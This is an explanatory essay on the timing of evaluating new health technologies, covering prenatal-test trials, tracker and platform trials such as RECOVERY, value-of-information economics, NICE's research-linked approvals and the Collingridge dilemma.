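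A later review combined the three randomised trials and concluded that amniocentesis in the second trimester was safer. The trials were early, but none started with the first patient. Obstetricians needed to have done at least 30 procedures to join the Canadian and European trials, and at least 20 to join the Danish one. By the end of 1984, centres around the world had reported more than 3,000 cases to an international registry. The European trial found no sign that results improved as it went on. Perhaps the obstetricians had done most of their learning beforehand, or skill mattered less than people thought.

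The technique also changed during the trials, as those who favour waiting would expect. Obstetricians increasingly went through the abdomen instead of the cervix. The Canadian trial had tested only the cervical route, so it provided little evidence about the newer one. The European organisers changed their protocol to let obstetricians choose, and 28% of the procedures used the abdominal route. The Danish trial gave the most direct comparison because it randomised women to the cervical route, the abdominal route or amniocentesis, but a leading advocate of the abdominal route did most of the sampling. His skill may partly explain the gap between the routes in the Danish trial, since an American trial that randomised 3,999 women between them found only minor differences.

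#### Who agreed to be randomised

Recruitment depended heavily on whether women could get the test elsewhere. Canadian centres agreed to offer it only within the trial, though a few women assigned to amniocentesis travelled to the United States for it. Some British centres adopted the same rule, and consumer groups encouraged women to take part. The two Danish centres also restricted the test, but other hospitals in Copenhagen offered it. Nine women assigned to amniocentesis went to one of those hospitals instead, and in May 1990 the researchers stopped assigning women to amniocentesis, partly because doing so had become difficult.

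The seven American centres were already offering both tests routinely when they tried to randomise women to one or the other. After four months of vigorous effort, four women had agreed. The researchers gave up randomising and compared women who had chosen each test, conceding that this could make the new test look safer than it was.

Women's preferences depended on what they believed about the risk. In a survey in Montreal before the Canadian trial, 82% preferred the new test if it was as safe as amniocentesis, but only 22% if it caused 5% more losses. Nobody yet knew which assumption was closer to the truth. In Ottawa, 307 of 440 eligible women declined the trial and chose amniocentesis, mostly because they feared a higher risk of loss. Among obstetricians surveyed in British Columbia and Montreal, 34% preferred the new test and 32% amniocentesis. Many individual women and doctors therefore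 had a preference, even though the profession as a whole was evenly split.

#### A harm that the trials missed

In 1991 doctors in Oxford reported five babies with limb defects after early chorionic villus sampling. The three randomised trials of the test had included about 10,000 women in total, too few to detect a moderate rise in so rare a defect. Researchers in seven American states later used records of 421,489 births to compare 131 babies who had limb deficiencies with 131 who had other birth defects. They linked the test to a sixfold increase in the risk of missing or shortened fingers and toes. They could not rule out that other differences between the mothers explained the increase, but a systematic review also found good evidence of a link.

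Mowatt and colleagues take this as support for Chalmers. Nobody had foreseen the harm, yet the women assigned to amniocentesis in the trials avoided it. The unforeseen harm also means that an early trial cannot replace surveillance afterwards. Doctors then took up amniocentesis at 10 to 14 weeks as another way to get an early result, especially in the United States, and largely ignored calls to randomise that too.

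### Tracker trials

The change of route illustrates the problem that Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues addressed in *Trials and fast changing technologies* (2000). They considered a trial comparing a surgically fitted device with medical treatment, during which a better version replaces the device. They argued for tracker trials, which start early and follow a technology through successive versions. Cook explains that the organisers change the randomisation as refinements and new options appear, and account for the changes in the analysis. Once the technique has settled, the same study can continue as a conventional full-scale trial.

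Suppose 600 patients a year join a trial of a new operation. Surgeons begin with version A, introduce a redesigned version B after a year, and stop using A a year after that.

| Year | Old operation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | – | 300 |

The trial adds B when enough surgeons are willing to randomise patients to it, and drops A when a monitoring committee finds it inferior or surgeons stop using it. The statisticians compare patients given each version only with those given the old operation in the same years, because the patients and their general care may change over time. For both A and B, this compares 500 patients with 500 given the old operation. A and B can be compared directly only in the second year, when each group had 200 patients.

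This flexibility reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If complications fall from 12% with the old operation to 8% with the new one, a conventional trial of the same 1,800 patients would have about an 81% chance of detecting the difference. The tracker trial would have about a 56% chance for either version on its own, and only about a 27% chance of detecting a difference of that size between A and B.

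Analysing the results by the surgeon's experience divides the patients again. The statisticians would compare B with the old operation separately for surgeons who had done fewer than 20 cases of B and for those who had done more. If each set had half the patients, the chance of detecting the same difference in each would be about 32%. Corrigan and colleagues note that surgical trials usually treat such analyses as secondary, so investigators don't choose the number of patients with them in mind.

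Statisticians can recover some power by assuming that successive versions have similar effects and pooling their results. This works well when the changes are small, but it would hide the benefit of a breakthrough redesign. The other remedy is to recruit more patients, which requires more hospitals. The same calculations apply to trials of AI tools that change version partway through.

According to Cook, nobody had run a complete tracker trial by 2009, although British trials of a technique for repairing weakened arteries from inside had adopted some features of the design. The obesity trial did something similar when it added a rival operation, sleeve gastrectomy, partway through.

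### RECOVERY

A platform trial is similar, but it tests several treatments under one protocol against a shared comparison group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. The best-known example is RECOVERY, which researchers at the University of Oxford set up for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, days after they had drafted the protocol. Doctors entered a few details on a website and received the patient's allocation. The trial assigned twice as many patients to usual care alone as to any one drug.

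Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, had many enthusiasts, and the US drug regulator had authorised its emergency use for COVID-19 in late March. By early June the RECOVERY researchers had found that it did not help. In their published results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients assigned to it died within 28 days, against 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to it, 22.9% died within 28 days, against 25.7% of the 4,321 who were not. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse, although that difference could have been due to chance.

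A doctor who had given either drug to every patient could not have learned this, because a difference of three deaths in a hundred is too small to notice on one ward. As in Canada, the authorities also discouraged use outside trials. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to hospitals strongly discouraging off-licence treatment and asking doctors to enrol patients in the national trials instead.

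An existing drug is much easier to test early than an operation that is still changing. Dexamethasone has a fixed composition, and doctors had decades of experience with its side effects. Any doctor could prescribe six milligrams a day as competently to a first patient as to a hundredth, and hospital pharmacies already stocked the drug. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which is quick to measure and needs little judgement, whereas a hernia repair may take years to fail. The pandemic also filled hospitals with eligible patients. RECOVERY is good evidence that a health service can randomise thousands of people within weeks, but it offers little guidance on what to do when surgeons are still redesigning the treatment.

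### Early failure and a good idea

Early randomisation could end the use of a good operation, because surgeons who are still learning it may produce poor results and hospitals may then refuse to pay for more. Cook describes a trial in which a newer, more extensive operation for stomach cancer caused more complications than the established one, contrary to earlier studies. Defenders of the newer operation replied that the surgeons had still been learning it.

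Chance adds to the danger, because a small trial can make the better operation look worse. If the true complication rate is 8% for the new operation and 12% for the old one, the new operation will still have more complications in about one in five trials with 50 patients per group. Organisers can guard against this by agreeing in advance that early results may stop the trial for serious harm but not for a lack of benefit, and by reporting results by surgeon's experience. Readers would also have to treat an early trial as provisional, which some will not do.

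But delaying a trial doesn't protect a new operation, because surgeons may discard it, rightly or wrongly, before anyone has tested it, as Corrigan and colleagues point out. Doctors also don't readily abandon a treatment because of a trial. Chalmers recorded that they gave the hormone stilbestrol to hundreds of thousands of pregnant women a year for at least ten years after five controlled trials had found it ineffective at preventing miscarriage. They stopped only when some of the daughters developed cancer. He chose such cases to make a point, so they don't show how often this happens. An operation with no company behind it may be abandoned more easily than a well-advertised drug. Even so, the objection is a stronger reason to interpret early results carefully than to do without a comparison group.

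### Surgeons who will not join

The second worry is that too few surgeons will take part, because some prefer one operation and others know how to do only one. Cook describes two designs that help. An expertise-based trial randomises patients to surgeons, each of whom does the operation he or she knows. This needs experts in both operations, preferably at the same hospital, and the results may not hold for other surgeons. The other design lets surgeons choose which comparisons they will accept. In a trial of three operations, a surgeon could randomise patients among all three or between only two.

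Offering the new technique only within a trial may also raise participation, although Cook calls the evidence for this limited and notes that it works only before the technique has spread. In the chorionic villus sampling trials, this restriction held across Canada but was not fully kept in Copenhagen, and the Americans could not impose it because their patients could already have the test on request. The restriction puts some pressure on patients, who must accept randomisation to have any chance of the new treatment. Chalmers would have answered that they lose nothing of known value. That answer is persuasive when a good standard treatment exists, but less so for a dying patient who has no other option.

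Mowatt and colleagues conceded that no health service could afford an early trial of every new technique, but Chalmers thought the expense easy to justify. One trial of aspirin after a heart attack had cost $17 million and found no benefit. He estimated that if drugs of this kind prevented a tenth of repeat attacks, the United States would have 20,000 fewer a year, each costing $10,000. He put the saving at $20 million a year, but his figures multiply to $200 million. Either sum would pay for a large trial within a year, if the drug worked and doctors changed their prescribing in response to the result.

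## The case for calculating when to run the trial

In his aspirin calculation, Chalmers compared the price of a trial with the money a successful drug would save. He left out the chance that the drug does not work and what happens to patients in the years before anyone knows whether it does. Health economists include both when they estimate what a health service can expect to gain from a trial now, a trial later or no trial at all. Their method gives no single date that suits every technique, but they can use it to compare the options for any one of them.

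### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, separate the question of which treatment patients should get on present evidence from the question of whether to collect more evidence and decide again later. They answer the first by comparing average net benefit. The net benefit of a new treatment is λ × (extra health) − (extra cost), where λ is the amount a payer will spend to gain one year of full health.

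They applied this to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Valuing a year of full health at $50,000, they estimated an average net benefit of $1,220 per patient over about four years, with a 68% chance that the drug was worth its cost. That probability is too low to pass a conventional statistical test. They argue that the payer should choose the drug for now, because refusing it until the evidence passes the test would leave patients worse off on average. Claxton (1999) had already made the case against relying on such tests in *The irrelevance of inference*.

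Uncertainty matters for the second question. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after more evidence rather than now. Its upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, the gain the payer could expect from learning the truth immediately and for free. This limit depends on how likely the present choice is to be wrong and how much would be lost if it were. If the limit is lower than the cost of a trial, the trial is not worth running. A real trial has a limited number of patients and leaves some doubt, so economists also calculate the expected value of sample information, which is the expected gain from a trial of a particular size and design. They subtract the trial's cost, repeat the calculation for other sizes, and choose the size with the highest net value.

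Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *The option value of delay in health technology assessment*, apply this to timing. A payer that waits can still adopt the technique or turn it down, but it loses that choice if it adopts irreversibly. The option value of delay is the value of keeping the choice open until the evidence arrives. They show that economists can estimate it as the expected value of sample information. If adoption is irreversible, the payer should delay and run a trial when this value exceeds the cost of the trial plus the benefit that patients miss while they wait. If adoption is reversible, the payer can also adopt the technique while a trial runs.

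### A worked example

Suppose a new technique is equally likely to bring a net gain of £1,000 per patient or a net loss of £800, compared with the present treatment. There are 10,000 suitable patients a year for ten years. A trial costs £5 million, takes two years and shows for certain which it is. These figures are invented.

If the payer adopts the technique now without a trial, the average gain is £100 per patient, or £10 million for all 100,000 patients. If it waits two years for the trial results, the first 20,000 patients get the old treatment. The remaining 80,000 gain £80 million if the technique is good, and the payer never adopts it if it is bad. If the payer adopts the technique while the trial runs, every patient benefits if it is good, but 20,000 patients lose £800 each before the payer stops if it is bad.

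| Choice | If the technique is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no trial | +£100m | −£80m | £10m |
| Delay two years for a trial | +£75m | −£5m | £35m |
| Adopt while a trial runs | +£95m | −£21m | £37m |

An analyst who considered only cost-effectiveness would recommend adopting the technique because its average gain is positive, but adopting it now would leave the payer £25 million worse off than waiting. Free, immediate and perfect information would be worth £40 million. The trial is worth less because it costs £5 million and its results come after two years, too late to benefit the first 20,000 patients.

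Adopting while the trial runs is worth £2 million more than the next best choice, provided that the trial can still run. The American centres that routinely offered both prenatal tests recruited only four women in four months. If adoption makes the trial impossible, the payer gets only the £10 million from adopting without a trial. Each percentage point of that risk costs £270,000 on average, so the £2 million advantage disappears once the risk exceeds about 7%. For an operation that surgeons are free to offer, the risk is probably much higher.

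Withdrawing a technique also costs money, because hospitals have bought equipment and trained staff. If withdrawal costs £4 million in the bad case, the expected cost is £2 million, which leaves no advantage to adopting early even if the trial is certain to go ahead. Eckermann and Willan point out that reversal costs make a trial less valuable, because the payer saves less by reversing and reversing is less often worthwhile. In the example, stopping after two years saves £64 million. If withdrawal cost more than that, the payer would keep a technique it knew to be bad, and the trial would have been wasted.

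The same arithmetic gives the cost of the habit that Buxton described. If the technique is already in use, postponing the trial by a year costs £4 million on average, because in the bad case another 10,000 patients lose £800 each. If the payer is withholding the technique until the trial is done, a year's postponement costs £5 million in missed benefit. People who call a trial premature may still be right, but only if the extra year improves the trial or the technique by more than the delay costs.

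#### What the example leaves out

A trial can give the wrong answer. If this one did so one time in four, delaying adoption would be worth £17 million and adopting during the trial £19 million, both still more than the £10 million from adopting without a trial. A short lifespan changes the result more. If a better technique replaces this one after three years instead of ten, adopting without a trial is worth £3 million, adopting during a trial is worth £2 million, and delaying is worth nothing. A two-year trial is then too slow to be useful, which is a serious problem for anything that its makers redesign every year or two.

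The example also gives the technique a fixed effect, though surgeons would still be learning and changing it. It leaves out price changes and the possibility that researchers abroad will run the trial. It assumes that every suitable patient gets the technique on the day the payer adopts it. New techniques usually take years to spread, and slower spread would reduce both the gains and the losses. The example values a benefit in year ten as highly as one today. It adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect, although a delay means that present patients wait for the sake of later ones.

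*Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, a recent paper on drug regulation, gives a similar example measured in years of good health. A two-year delay loses 127.4 years, but the better-informed decision gains 435.5, for a net gain of 308.1. Here too, the result would be a net loss if the research took long enough or the drug's useful life were short.

### Paying for a technique only within research

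In 1992, official advice in the UK was to pay for unevaluated care only within research. This is the delay option in the example, with the payer rather than the surgeons in control. It creates a barrier for operations somewhat like the one regulators impose on drugs.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to fund, has had the option of linking a treatment's use to further research since it was set up. In *Informing a decision framework*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) worked out for NICE when to use this option. They distinguish "only in research", under which patients can have a treatment only by joining a study, from "approval with research", under which everyone can have it while researchers collect more evidence.

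They reduce the decision to seven questions. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective? Would approving it commit money that can't be recovered? Does more research seem worthwhile? Could that research still happen after approval? Will other uncertainties, such as the price, be resolved over time? Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs? Do the benefits of early approval exceed what is lost by it? NICE's appraisals had usually stopped after the first question.

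On this reasoning, a payer may be right to refuse general funding to a treatment it expects to be good value, because approval can prevent the research that would show whether it is. Once NICE approves a treatment, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for another trial, and clinicians are unlikely to think it ethical to randomise patients to go without it. But McGregor argued that rare harms and the improvement that comes with practice may be visible only when a treatment is in wide use. In that case the payer might instead approve a treatment it expects to be poor value, if what it learns is worth more than the loss.

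A lower price can also justify adopting at once. In the worked example, the technique is good value by £100 per patient at its present price. But if adoption rules out a trial, the price would have to fall by about £417 per patient before adopting at once was as good as delaying. Claxton and Palmer's team conclude that, in general, the price at which a payer should approve a treatment outright is always lower than the price at which it just looks cost-effective. A manufacturer can therefore accept restricted use at a high price, cut the price, or do the trial before launch.

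#### How the schemes fared

NICE used research conditions sparingly. Of its 184 appraisals up to January 2010, 40 included one in draft or final guidance. NICE dropped the condition from the final guidance in 11 of these. The other 29 consisted of 25 "only in research" recommendations and four approvals with research.

NICE also used research conditions least where they would have been most useful. Its faster appraisal process was for single treatments close to being licensed, when evidence is thinnest. Only one piece of final guidance from that process (about 2%) carried a research condition, against 19% from the older process for comparing several treatments.

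Some recommendations specified the research in detail. For a new way of preparing cervical smears, NICE asked for pilot projects to measure test results, laboratory productivity and the effect on general practice. Other recommendations simply restricted a drug to clinical trials, and critics suspected that these restrictions were a "polite no". NICE had no budget to commission the trials, so unless a public funder or the manufacturer paid for one, patients had no trial to join.

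Approval with research has a different weakness, because the payer loses its leverage over the manufacturer once it approves the treatment. If the manufacturer failed to do the promised study, NICE could in theory withdraw the treatment, but it would then be refusing new patients something it had given earlier ones on the same evidence. Claxton and colleagues thought this would be unfair and that the threat of withdrawal was therefore not credible. They wanted contracts with enforceable penalties instead.

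The quality of the research mattered as much as whether it was done. In Britain the health department agreed to supply certain multiple sclerosis drugs while researchers followed the patients, and to adjust the price so that a year of full health cost no more than £36,000. The adjustments depended on how well the drugs worked, which was difficult to tell because the study had no control group. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, relied on a registry of patients with implanted defibrillators, which did not provide the survival data it needed. Medicare's trial of surgery for emphysema did randomise patients, though critics thought it took too long.

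Ontario's arrangement was better in one respect, because it made somebody responsible for producing the evidence, which NICE's "only in research" recommendations did not. The province set aside money for field evaluations of technologies whose evidence was too weak, and sometimes paid for a technology, such as one type of scanner, only within the study. The budget was modest and often did not cover the full cost of an evaluation.

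These are a few well-known cases, so they do not give a success rate. They suggest that the worked example overvalues the adopt-and-trial option. The example assumed that the trial either gives the right answer or never happens, but the multiple sclerosis scheme went ahead and still left the main question open.

#### Whether the restriction is fair

Claxton and Palmer's team reject the objection that "only in research" forces sick people into trials. They argue that coercion involves a threat, whereas a trial is an offer, because patients who decline still receive standard NHS care. They concede that the incentive to enrol is strong and that people who live far from a study hospital lose out for no good reason.

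They find equipoise a harder problem, because researchers may be fairly sure that a new drug works better than the old one and uncertain only whether it works well enough to justify its price. A randomised trial would give half its patients what is probably the worse treatment, to protect other patients whose care would lose funding if the NHS bought the drug. Claxton and colleagues think this acceptable, since rejecting the drug outright would give everyone the worse treatment. But they warn that ethics committees may refuse, because they are used to equipoise meaning uncertainty about which treatment works better. They also acknowledge a reason to favour present patients, because the benefit of early approval is nearer and more certain than the benefit of a trial whose results may never appear.

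NICE has since moved some way towards faster access. In its early value assessments of promising diagnostics and devices, it identifies gaps in the evidence and considers whether the NHS should use a product while the missing evidence is collected, according to *Methods used in early value assessments for nice*. Patients get new products sooner, but the NHS risks using some for which that evidence is never collected.

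### Assessment that starts early and continues

Buxton thought evaluation was still worth attempting despite his remark. In a 1995 paper on economic evaluation subtitled "Undertake it early and often", he, Mark Sculpher and Michael Drummond proposed starting with a rough economic model when clinical research begins and revising it as results come in. Nobody then has to choose one right moment to evaluate, because the first assessment only has to guide the next piece of research. Economists later called this early health technology assessment and extended it to products that exist only as ideas.

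*Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* is a Dutch study of a system that guides surgeons during difficult operations. It used the first available clinical data to calculate the value of perfect information over ten years for the 1,634 patients a year who might benefit. A funder can use this result to judge whether a trial is worth considering before the technique has had time to spread.

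Grutters, Govers and colleagues (2019), in *Problems and Promises of Health Technologies*, reviewed 32 early assessments that their own group had made of 30 non-drug innovations. Half of the innovations were still ideas or under development. When there were no clinical data, the team often used headroom analysis, which compares present care with the best that an innovation could achieve. They also calculated how effective or how cheap an innovation would have to be to be worth buying.

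Some of the advice was valuable. One device was meant to prevent the side effects that led patients to take less of an expensive drug. The team found recent studies in which these patients did no better on the full dose than on a lower one, so even a device that worked perfectly would mostly increase spending on the drug. Another product was meant to help patients take their medicine as prescribed, and the evidence suggested its makers should focus on people who were taking too much.

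But not one of the 32 assessments ended in a firm recommendation to stop, although economists had promoted the method as a way to "fail fast, fail cheap". Federici and Torbica (2021) suggest an explanation in *Expanding the Role of Early Health Economic Modelling*. If analysts assume that an innovation will work at least as well as present care, there is always some price at which it is worth buying. The worked example would easily pass such a test, since it gains £1,000 per patient in the best case. It may also matter that manufacturers, mostly small ones, commissioned 91% of the assessments, though Grutters and colleagues had no payer-commissioned assessments to compare them with. Early assessment of this kind is more useful for improving a product than for checking whether people should use it.

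The purpose of early assessment was still under discussion in 2025, when a working group led by Grutters agreed on a definition through rounds of expert voting. The group defined early assessment as assessment that informs decisions about further development, research or investment by evaluating "the potential value of a conceptual or actual health technology". Goodman (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, welcomed this as a return to the technology assessment of the 1960s and 1970s, whose practitioners looked especially for unintended, indirect and delayed effects. He thought health assessors had since narrowed their attention to clinical results and public spending.

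Goodman wanted many others besides official agencies to assess new technologies early. In one of his examples, a hospital network considering an artificial intelligence platform to run its computer systems would examine patient safety, privacy, staffing, energy use and bias, and repeat this as the technology changes. In another, an investor estimates when to sell a biotechnology company. The investor wants to know whether a buyer will come forward, which is a poor substitute for knowing whether patients benefit.

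### When the inputs are guesses

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers at an early stage. Value-of-information calculations need probabilities for their inputs, but Grutters and colleagues avoided assigning them early on because they thought many of the uncertainties were too hard to quantify. They also thought that a distribution of possible results would give a false impression of precision, which they called pseudo-certainty.

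The donepezil study shows that such inputs can rest on opinion, even when analysts handle it carefully. The trial had lasted 24 weeks, and the result depended on how long the drug went on working afterwards. The analysts used the judgements of 13 clinical experts, which averaged 78 weeks with a standard deviation of 47. They did not treat these as 13 independent pieces of evidence, because that would have made the estimate look far more precise than it was.

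Federici and Torbica answer that probabilities are the best way to express this kind of uncertainty, even early on, and that people should decide using what they know at the time. Analysts can also improve on opinion alone. One group modelled hip fractures using the force of a fall, the share of that force that reaches the bone, and the bone's strength. They could then estimate how well protective pads would work before testing them in patients.

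The answer is convincing up to a point, because a payer who refuses to guess still has to decide. In the worked example, adopting without a trial is the best choice only if the technique is more than 92% likely to be good, or more than 75% likely if adoption would rule out a trial. Anyone who adopts it without a trial is acting as if they were that confident. A rough guess is often enough, because if adoption would rule out a trial, delaying adoption to run one is best whenever the chance that the technique is good is between about 6% and 75%. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* (2017) explains that technology-adoption models have the same structure, in which it is best to adopt above an upper threshold, reject below a lower one and gather evidence in between.

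The choice between delaying and adopting during a trial is much more sensitive to the guess.

| Chance that the technique is good | Delay for a trial | Adopt while a trial runs | Delay is better if the chance of losing the trial exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £27m | £25.4m | 0% |
| 50% | £35m | £37m | 7% |
| 60% | £43m | £48.6m | 27% |
| 70% | £51m | £60.2m | 65% |

Two reasonable committee members could put the chance that adoption would prevent a trial at 50% and 70%, and so disagree about whether patients should have the technique next month. The 7% in the example is therefore not a rule of thumb. Both members would still agree that somebody should run a trial, and they could spend their time discussing how likely adoption is to prevent it.

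No calculation can include a harm that nobody has thought of. An economist modelling the new prenatal test in 1983 would have included miscarriages, and perhaps the value of an earlier result, but not babies born with missing fingers. The economist would therefore have undervalued both the trials and the surveillance that came after them. The British writer David Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance.

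## The Collingridge dilemma and the case for keeping technology changeable

A value-of-information calculation starts from a list of things that might turn out to be true. David Collingridge, of Aston University, studied decisions for which nobody can write that list. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are known, the technology has become hard to change. Writers on technology policy now call this the Collingridge dilemma, and usually call its two halves the information problem and the power problem.

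People tend to quote the version of Collingridge's dilemma that begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) does. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote a more careful version from page 19 of his book. There Collingridge claims that people know too little early on to justify controlling a technology, and that by the time the harm is apparent "control has become costly and slow". He thought control was often, but not always, impossible.

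### From the motor car to the power station

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, the car had become very difficult to change. Collingridge attributed this to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many others. Changing the car, for example, means also changing refineries, filling stations and suburbs too spread out for buses.

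He showed how this dependence can reinforce itself in energy planning, a pattern he called the hedging circle. Planners worry much more about running short of electricity than about having one power station too many, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large central stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand grows roughly as forecast and the planners seem to have been right. To planners who reason this way, saving energy or building small local plants always looks like the riskier choice.

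The planners act reasonably at each step. If being one station short costs ten times as much as having one too many, a planner who wants the lowest expected cost should keep building until the chance of a shortage is about one in eleven. When a station takes ten years to build, that margin has to cover ten years of forecasting error. When a plant takes one year, the margin has to cover only one year's error, so the planner can wait before deciding. The long building time therefore causes much of the overbuilding, but people overlook it when they argue about the forecast.

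Genus and Stirling draw two other obstacles from the book. Competing firms or countries may all try to improve the same technology faster than their rivals, and stop looking for alternatives. Experts can also defend the technology they know against criticism, especially when most of them work for the organisations that promote it. Collingridge called one version of this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

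### Choosing what is cheap to correct

Collingridge also proposed a remedy for the dilemma. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he believed that people inevitably make mistakes, and he thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. He argued that people should instead prefer decisions they can easily correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little harm in the meantime, and if they can undo that harm quickly and cheaply.

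He said one sign of such an option is a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it fails. He also looked for technologies whose performance suffers little from a wrong decision, and he wanted people to keep several alternatives going rather than rely on one. The warning signs were a long lead time, a large unit size, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

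The hormone stilbestrol shows why mistakes should be quick to discover as well as easy to correct. It caused cancers in patients' daughters that took many years to appear, and stopping the drug could not undo them. Yet it looks like an excellent choice by the signs that Collingridge listed for large projects, because a pill needs no special buildings and a doctor can stop prescribing it immediately.

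According to Genus and Stirling, researchers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. This may be why *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) criticises the dilemma for identifying a timing problem without explaining what produces it. The criticism is fair to the two sentences people quote but less fair to the book, where Collingridge uses the hedging circle, competition and expert dogma to explain why control becomes difficult. He says less about why effects are hard to foresee, beyond noting that a technology's development depends on too many unknown factors.

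### How Collingridge's problem differs from Buxton's

Buxton asked whether researchers can still measure an effect they already have in mind, such as survival after a heart transplant, while Collingridge asked whether anyone can still control effects that nobody foresaw. People sometimes treat their remarks as the same idea, and both do describe a time that seems too early to act and another that is too late.

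| | Buxton's law | Collingridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to find out | Whether the technique is better than the old one | What else it will do once many people use it |
| Why it seems too early | Users are still learning and the technique is changing, so a comparison may mislead | The effects have not appeared, so nobody knows what to look for |
| Why it becomes too late | Patients and clinicians no longer accept the old option | Other technologies, firms and habits depend on the new one |
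| Whose agreement is needed | Every patient and clinician who joins the trial | Whoever has authority over the technology |
| What to do | Assess early and repeat the assessment | Choose options whose errors are cheap to find and correct |

It can be too late to test a technique in a randomised trial but not too late to control its use. American centres that already offered chorionic villus sampling could no longer run a randomised trial of it, but they could have stopped offering the test or done it later in pregnancy. Neither change would have required patients to accept random assignment.

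Smartphones are the opposite case. No government could realistically withdraw them now, but a researcher can still pay some users to give theirs up for a month and compare them with users who kept theirs. That trial would show how going without a phone affects someone whose friends all have one. Many of the effects that people worry about come from almost everyone having a phone, and the trial would not measure those.

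A perfectly designed randomised trial of the car in 1908 would have found no smog, because a few hundred cars don't produce enough to measure. Researchers can run a trial early enough to satisfy Buxton and still learn nothing about the harm that worried Collingridge. They can detect such harms only once a technology is in wide use, which is why he put so much weight on being able to change course afterwards.

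The two remedies can also conflict. Those who would delay a trial want the technique to settle first, whereas Collingridge wanted it to stay easy to alter. In principle a technique can be both settled and easy to alter, since hospitals can perform an operation in the same way for years and still be able to drop it. In practice, the things that help a technique settle, such as shared equipment, formal training and agreed standards, also make it hard to give up. A tracker trial eases the conflict because it does not need a settled technique.

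### Learning while a technology is still being shaped

Several later writers thought that Collingridge had drawn too sharp a line between the people who make a technology and the society that tries to control it. Constructive technology assessment, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, brings firms, regulators, insurers and campaign groups together to discuss a technology during its design, when its makers can still alter it, in the hope that each will raise problems the others would miss. Genus and Stirling approve of its attention to politics but observe that scientists, funders and firms tend to dominate such exercises, while ordinary citizens have much less influence. They similarly criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could influence decisions about it.

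Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma assumes that a technology passes from an early phase to a late one, that knowledge means knowledge of consequences, and that control comes from actors outside the research. They think these assumptions are now hard to defend because much research has a practical purpose from the start. Outsiders can therefore debate what a research programme is for when its agenda is being set, without waiting for its effects. This is useful for projects with objectionable aims but helps less with unforeseen harm. The inventors of the car did not intend to produce smog, so a debate about their purposes would have missed it.

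The standards people use to judge a technology may change along with it. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied how people gave new meanings to privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. They argue that such observation allows modest forecasts based on how people are already responding, though people who comment online about a new gadget may not resemble everyone else. The study also adds a difficulty to the dilemma, because if a technology changes what people mean by privacy, their later acceptance of it is weak evidence that the early worries were mistaken.

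#### Introduction as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, goes furthest in accepting that people learn about a technology by using it. He proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and asking whether that experiment is acceptable. In a 2016 paper he listed 16 conditions for judging this, drawing on the principles of medical research ethics. For example, there should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and somebody should monitor what happens. Those in charge should contain the risks, expand use gradually, be able and willing to stop, and avoid locking society into the technology. The people affected should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment.

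Chalmers also regarded untested operations as experiments, but he wanted surgeons to randomise. Van de Poel's conditions do not require a comparison group, which limits what we can learn from such an experiment. Monitoring can detect a harm that is rare and striking, like missing fingers in newborns, but it would probably have missed the benefit of dexamethasone.

The right to withdraw is also much easier to honour for a patient, who can refuse an operation, than for a pedestrian, who cannot refuse other people's exhaust fumes. Van de Poel's conditions are hardest to meet for the technologies that spread furthest, and a strict reading would rule out many of them. Liebert and Schmidt likewise worry that Collingridge's own criteria might stop anyone from developing new technologies at all.

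### How firmly technologies become entrenched

One objection to the dilemma is that it turns two matters of degree into an either-or choice. Croy points out that an electric car in 1990 was new in a much weaker sense than a petrol car in 1908, because engineers and planners could forecast many of its effects from decades of experience with cars. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

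The legal scholar Edward Parson makes this objection in most detail in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, drawing on half a century of experience with environmental and safety risks. He distinguishes new technologies from new ways of causing harm. An engine may be entirely new, but chemists know what burning its fuel will release and what that does to lungs. Most of the successes in pollution control involved new technologies that caused familiar harms. Regulators caught up, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

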